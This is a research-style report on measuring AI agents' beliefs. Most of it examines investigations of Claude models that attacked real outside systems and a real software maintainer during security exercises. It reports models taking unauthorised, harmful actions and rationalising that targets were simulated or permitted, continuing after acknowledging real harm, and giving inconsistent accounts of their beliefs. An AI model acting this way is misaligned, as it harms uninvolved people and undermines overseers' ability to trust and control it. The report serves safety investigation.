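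Even a perfect record of the task state may not change what an agent does. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, had agents carry out projects of up to dozens of conversational turns, in which users cancelled some steps and mentioned finished ones again. With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B handled 38% of the projects without error. An exact checklist of finished, blocked and cancelled steps raised this to 55%. Telling the agent at each turn what the checklist implied raised it to 84%, and blocking actions that conflicted with the recorded state raised it to 98%. In one case, the agent correctly noted that a step was already marked as done and then did it again, so a more accurate belief would not have prevented the error.

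These figures are for an agent that did not reason before each turn, and the differences shrank when it did. Blocking also depends on the software having the right state. In another test, where agents had to recognise a cue in ordinary text, enforcing the software's judgement made a smaller model do worse than with the transcript alone.

### Choosing what to score

An engineer measuring an agent's beliefs should start with the facts that could change the outcome. For an agent that runs for weeks, *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) lists candidates beyond ordinary memories, including permissions, credentials, unfinished commitments and effects on outside systems. Scoring each fact separately is better than combining them, because an agent that is wrong about a payment and one that is wrong about a room's contents may get the same total. Plans and rule violations are also worth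 recording, but in a separate score.

How often to score an agent's beliefs depends on how long errors last. If a wrong belief lasts three steps and the engineer checks every tenth step, there is a 30% chance of catching it. When the true state comes from a database, checking every step takes little work. If each check requires questioning the agent or calling another model, the most useful times to check are before an action that can't be undone, after any edit to the agent's history, and before the final report.

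Where possible, a program should compare the agent's beliefs with the true state. Zhang and colleagues gave every step of a project a completion code and every request a work-order number, so their program could check exactly what the agent had done. Language-model judges are more reliable when they are given the answer. In STALE, the judge was given a description of what had changed and agreed with human readers 95.8% of the time, whereas Advani's judges had to infer from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded. The judge should also be independent of the agent's training. In Agent-BRACE, the same model supplied part of the training reward and later judged which of the agent's claims were true, so the agent may have learned to write claims that this judge would accept.

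Errors in reading the agent's belief can easily outnumber errors in the belief itself. Suppose an agent is wrong about a door on 5% of steps, and the extractor misreads its belief on 10% of steps, whether the belief is right or wrong. The measured error rate is then

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

and only about a third of the apparent errors are real. Misreadings also make wrong beliefs look shorter than they are. If the agent is wrong for ten steps in a row, there is only a 35% chance that the extractor will read all ten correctly, and otherwise the agent will seem to have recovered at some point.

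Rules for scoring unreadable answers can have a similar effect. Chattopadhayay and Halder compared their separate belief module with a language model that described its belief in words. When they couldn't extract valid probabilities from the description, they recorded an equal probability for every state. With two states, this gives a log loss of 0.69, even if the text correctly described the agent as almost certain. The rule can also give a confidently wrong agent a better score than it should get. Reporting these cases separately would show how much they affect the comparison.

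To correct for misreadings, an engineer can have people label a sample of steps and use it to estimate how often the extractor reports an error that isn't there (f) and how often it misses a real one (m). The true error rate is then approximately

(measured rate − f) ÷ (1 − f − m)

which for the example is 0.04 ÷ 0.8, or 5%. The sample has to be large enough to estimate f accurately. If the engineer put it at 12% instead of 10%, the corrected error rate would be about 2.6%, roughly half the true figure.

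## An investigation of Claude agents that took the real internet for a simulation

In the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag, on a fictional company's computer. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet.

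The hidden state here is whether the systems a model could reach were real or simulated. The investigators knew afterwards that the systems were real, but not what the models had believed or whether those beliefs had determined what the models did.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributed the incidents mainly to the agents' false belief that everything within reach was part of the exercise. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It focuses on three models: Mythos 5, the older Opus 4.7, and an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5.

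It was reasonable at first to believe the internet was simulated, since the instructions implied it and such exercises often contain realistic details. But that belief should have weakened over the almost 1,900 actions Mythos 5 took. Suppose an agent starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the internet is real, and each output it receives is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. Seven independent outputs would raise the probability to 56%, and 14 would raise it to 99.4%.

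### The same evidence without the context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, the investigators showed each output from its run, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. They compared the answers with what Mythos 5 had written during the run in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before it acts. They made the same comparison for the research model.

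| Model | Copies that saw one output alone: "real" | During the run: "real" | During the run: "simulated" | During the run: unclear or no comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| Research model | 66% | 31% | 38% | 31% |

The research model's figures cover only the period when it was debating whether the internet was real. This partly explains why it mentioned signs of reality more often than Mythos 5 did.

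Apart from the difference in context, the copies had to answer the question, whereas Mythos 5 could ignore it. But even among the outputs it commented on, Mythos 5 called fewer than one in 50 a sign of the real internet.

The copies also lacked the instruction that there was no internet access, so they started from a different prior. An agent with a strong prior can reasonably still believe that its environment is simulated after seeing a realistic output, but Mythos 5 often treated such output as evidence for a simulation, which a strong prior doesn't justify. For example, after finding several real internet domains, it wrote that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Showing the copies the original instructions along with each output would separate the effect of the instructions from that of the agent's own earlier reasoning.

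The research model wrote about 50,000 tokens investigating whether it was in a simulation. Some of its evidence did favour a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. When the investigators replayed this period, the model decided that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays.

No observation could distinguish a perfect replica from the real internet, so their relative probability depends only on the prior. Suppose an agent initially gives 1% to the real internet, 0.01% to a perfect replica, and the rest to a cruder simulation. Once the evidence rules out the cruder simulation, the probability that the internet is real is 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 99%. A low prior for the replica seems sensible, because copying the whole internet is much harder than leaving a connection open by mistake.

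### Questions at successive points

The investigators also cut off the transcript of Mythos 5's run at many points and asked the model at each one whether its actions might affect real systems. The table shows roughly how often it acknowledged that they might.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it committed to a harmful plan (action 70) | 88%, the peak |
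| Up to action 170 | 60% |
| Action 250 | 15% |
| From there to the first compaction (action 870) | 5% to 25% |
| After the first compaction, including when it carried out the plan (action 1,400) | Near zero |
| After the second compaction (action 1,690) | 40%, then 30% |

An ideal reasoner's probability for the true state rises on average as evidence comes in. In Mythos 5's answers, that probability fell for most of the run, starting after it had committed to the plan.

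The answers also jumped from near zero to 40% at the second compaction, when software replaced the older part of the long record with a summary. A compaction adds no new evidence about the internet, so the jump suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the record described the situation. Asking just before this compaction would have given a very different picture from asking just after it.

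Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the investigators described the question as a private note that operators would not read. A sincere report of a belief should not depend on who will read it. However, a promise of privacy may also lead the model to infer that there is something to confess, and Anthropic does not consider the effect large. The acknowledgement rate was also slightly lower just after dangerous actions (13%) than after other actions (17%).

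When Mythos 5 did allow for some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

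### Editing the evidence

To find out whether Mythos 5's stated belief affected its actions, the investigators used resampling. They went back to action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. At each point, they edited the output it had just received or inserted a new one, then let it continue for five turns. Some edits made the internet look more real, for instance by adding genuine certificate information, and others made it look fake.

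At action 67, evidence of reality raised the share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model took the next step outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations, whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of continuations, depending on the condition. In one continuation, the model wrote that the target looked like the real thing, or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

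The rise from 11% to 88% is in the share of continuations that mentioned a possibility, so it doesn't establish that the model's belief changed without affecting its actions. A model that thinks there is a 10% chance that its target is real may mention that chance every time. When the investigators ended the continuations with a question about real-world impact, 17% of the answers acknowledged such impact after evidence of reality, compared with 10% without any edit, and the error bars overlapped. The edits may therefore have changed what the model wrote much more than what it believed.

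A stronger edit did change its actions. The investigators added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulated service. Mythos 5 then never pursued its original plan, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

These results would all fit an agent that stops only when it is nearly certain that its target is real. If it needed to be 95% sure, raising its belief from 5% to 50% would change its reasoning but not its actions. Researchers could test for such a threshold by asking for a numerical probability in every continuation and strengthening the evidence in small steps.

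Where a message appeared in the record also made a large difference. In another test, the investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Continuations in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder's wording was the same each time, but it had less effect after a few turns of the model's own activity. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. It makes the other resampling results harder to interpret, because an edit just before an action may work partly because it is recent. The continuations also start from a record that already contains questionable behaviour, which the model may just be continuing.

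The research model's actions followed its stated belief more closely. Late in its original run, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. The investigators replayed the run from this point, with different edits, for up to ten actions.

| Edit | Replays in which the research model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
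| Inserted thought that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Inserted neutral thought | 14% |
| Inserted thought that the situation is real | 100% |

The model always stopped once its reasoning included the plain statement that the situation was real. The inserted thought supplied that conclusion, which the model rarely drew from the evidence without help. The original run was therefore lucky, at least over a short stretch. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

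### Reading the activations

Mythos 5's activations gave weaker evidence. The investigators used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into short text descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the description contained a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text raised that possibility.

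They also measured how closely the activations resembled those that usually come before words such as "probably" and "perhaps". The resemblance was elevated at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. This may reflect uncertainty that did not appear in the model's written output, but the difference is small.

The autoencoders' descriptions can also contain invented details, and the word "real" is ambiguous. One description referred to a "real" payment page, which might mean only that the page had loaded and worked. It would be useful to measure how often the same signal appears when a model correctly says that it is in a sealed exercise. If that rate were also 19%, the signal would not be evidence of what the model believed. Even a reliable signal would not show whether the information influenced the model's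 actions.

The investigators then applied the autoencoders to answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless. For 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), their descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the phrase may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

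The research model allowed a more informative comparison. A stable rationalisation signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model found a reason to continue, and in none of those in which it accepted that its targets were real and stopped. But at most 15 answers were in the group that stopped, and at a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 would contain no such signal about half the time by chance.

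### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment (their tendency to behave as their developers intend). The models had been led "arguably reasonably" to believe that real systems were simulated. The main evidence that they believed this was that they regularly wrote it in their chains of thought.

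In September, Anthropic conceded that, in its hurry to disclose the incidents, it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs. Later tests showed that Mythos 5 could recognise each piece of evidence when it saw it separately, that its answers varied with the wording and timing of the question, and that moderately strong evidence that the environment was real did not change its actions. A sincere and reasonable mistake would probably not produce all three results.

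The July account already contained a warning sign. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognise the genuine authorities behind some security certificates and because the computers correctly gave the year as 2026. The date may surprise a model trained mostly on older text, but it is poor evidence of a simulation, because a model should expect to be used after its training ends.

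The July report also noted that only the most recent of the three models had stopped when it recognised that its target was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. In the replays, the same model usually carried on, which undermines that suggestion.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic did not find that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading.

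### A second incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, independently found that Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations during an AISI exercise. In this case, the testers had deliberately provided internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 targeted a programmer who maintains a publicly available piece of software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run from a compaction and made up to 16 edits to its summary. Each edit suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the internet was real. In one set of replays, the model continued its task while a simulator supplied the responses, so that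 nobody was harmed. In another, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it still continued the attack in three of 25 replays.

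Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. But this result depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The investigators also judged 15 of the reasons that models gave for calling the maintainer simulated to be clearly invalid. Mythos 5 noted in 90% of its answers that the software came with a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such files, so one is about as likely to be there if the maintainer is real as if the maintainer is simulated, and its presence shouldn't change the odds. In 34% of its answers, the model argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution and that the maintainer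 must therefore be part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution, which is the point in dispute.

A model can also recognize that it is on the real internet but mistake the people there for part of an exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes the agent's reasoning that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real". The agent still treated the developers there as part of the exercise. An investigator who asked the agent only whether GitHub was real would have missed its false belief about the developers.

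### Error, bias or indifference

The models' training is one reason to think the error was sincere. Much of it takes place in simulated environments, where the conclusion that nothing is real is usually correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds, correct in these cases, that a website or application was fake. A model could learn from such training to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure.

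This prior can't explain the whole error, because the fresh copies of Mythos 5 had the same training and still judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. The false instruction about internet access could account for some of the difference, but it doesn't explain why the model admitted possible harm often at action 70 and rarely at action 250, since the instruction was the same at both points.

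Biased reasoning explains more of the evidence, including the direction of the errors, the drop in admissions after Mythos 5 had committed itself, and its backing down when asked why it was continuing. Lack of ability is a poor explanation, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did.

Momentum could produce a similar pattern without any bias towards finishing the task. A language model continues the text in front of it, so after many pages that call the internet a simulation, it is likely to keep calling it one. One of the AISI experiments helps to distinguish these explanations. In the replays with all 16 edits, the summary said clearly that the maintainer was real, yet Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more and more often as it worked. Its answers should have stayed the same if it were only repeating its record. This favours a bias that comes from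 the task, although the model's new reasoning was also accumulating in the record.

Two other findings suggest that the task contributed to the behavior. When the investigators gave the research model an approved way to abandon an impossible exercise without penalty, it did so within four turns in every replay that started when its original target disappeared. In replays that started later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Anthropic also compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that had more training on accepting legitimate obstacles, both developed from the same partly trained model. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, the partly trained model averaged about 5.2, the released version 4.1 and the version with the extra training 2.8.

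The research model's admissions of bias are less persuasive. When the investigators asked whether its reasoning was biased, it agreed at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. But they had told it in the question that it had accepted evidence of a simulation and explained away evidence of reality, and an agreeable model might agree whether or not that was true.

An indifferent model would act the same whether or not the internet was real. Mythos 5 never systematically tested which was true, and on five occasions it remarked that its next step would work either way. But none of those steps was harmful, so they may reflect only ordinary efficiency. Complete indifference also seems hard to square with the evidence, because the statement that the host was live stopped the original plan every time.

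A high tolerance for harming real people, which is a milder form of indifference, fits better. Suppose going ahead gains 1 if the target is simulated and loses L if it is real. Stopping is better whenever L is above 19 if the probability that the target is real is 5%, and whenever L is above 99 if it is 1%. Breaking into a stranger's computer is arguably more than 99 times as bad as failing an exercise, so Mythos 5 should have stopped even if its lowest estimate had been sincere and well founded. Correcting its belief from 5% to 50% would not fix a policy that accepts such risks.

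The AISI replays come closest to showing complete indifference, because the model continued even when its answers acknowledged real harm. But asking a model about harm draws its attention to it. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the replays in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model may answer correctly when asked but never consider the question while it works, like the maze agent that correctly reported a wall and then walked into it.

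The difference matters for deciding what a model believes. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent believes a claim only if it would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. Mythos 5 passes this test in Anthropic's experiment, since it dropped its original plan when told that the host was real. In the AISI experiment it mostly fails, because stating that the maintainer was real changed its answers but not its actions, so what it said about the maintainer did not predict what it would do.

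Biased reasoning combined with a high tolerance for risk fits more of the results than sincere error or complete indifference. The same model could still have been sincerely mistaken at one point and indifferent at another. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its account of its own reasoning.

### A false belief about permission

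Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real. The fictional company in its exercise had almost the same name as a real one, and after failing to find the flag on the intended system, the model came across the real company's website. In its chain of thought, the model described the site and its users as real, but it attacked the site anyway.

The investigators questioned it at points during the attack. In 89% of its answers it said that the company was real, and in 75% that it had authorisation to access the system. When asked what the system was, it gave average probabilities of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to an uninvolved real company. With the payoffs above, a 25% chance of attacking an uninvolved company is worth the risk only if L is below 3.

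Resampling showed which of these beliefs affected its actions.

| Edit to the record | Continuations in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made none, because the model already accepted that it was. An investigator who tested only the model's belief about whether the company was real would have found that belief accurate and missed the error about scope.

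The notice and the operator's note contained orders as well as evidence, so Opus 4.7 may have been obeying them without changing its belief. A neutral fact, such as a list of the exercise's actual partners, would have been a cleaner test of whether the belief changed. The model's answers under questioning do suggest that it had little basis for the belief. When the investigators asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. Unprompted, it raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

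The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and followed a similar pattern. The model never called the environment simulated in its reasoning, but it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone uninvolved in only 1%. It had first tried to abandon the task and tried seven more times later, but a software fault prevented it from stopping. Anthropic has examined this incident in less depth than the others.

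### Testing newer models

Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercises to see how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors.

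In these tests, though, the environment was fake, so a model that calls it fake has a true belief, and perhaps a justified one if the simulation has obvious flaws. The tests can show that a model is willing to do harm when it thinks nothing is real, but they can't directly measure how often it would mistake a real system for a simulation.

The problem is likely to grow as models get better at recognising tests. In simulated exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. They left the model out of their main analysis of the Mythos 5 incident for a similar reason. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored highly for awareness of being tested in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. It also criticises Anthropic for giving little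 or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

### Independent review

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for a separate review.

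METR does not appear to have published findings from either investigation by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is about a different document and is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can check Anthropic's reading of the chain of thought. To repeat the autoencoder analysis, they would need access to the model's activations.
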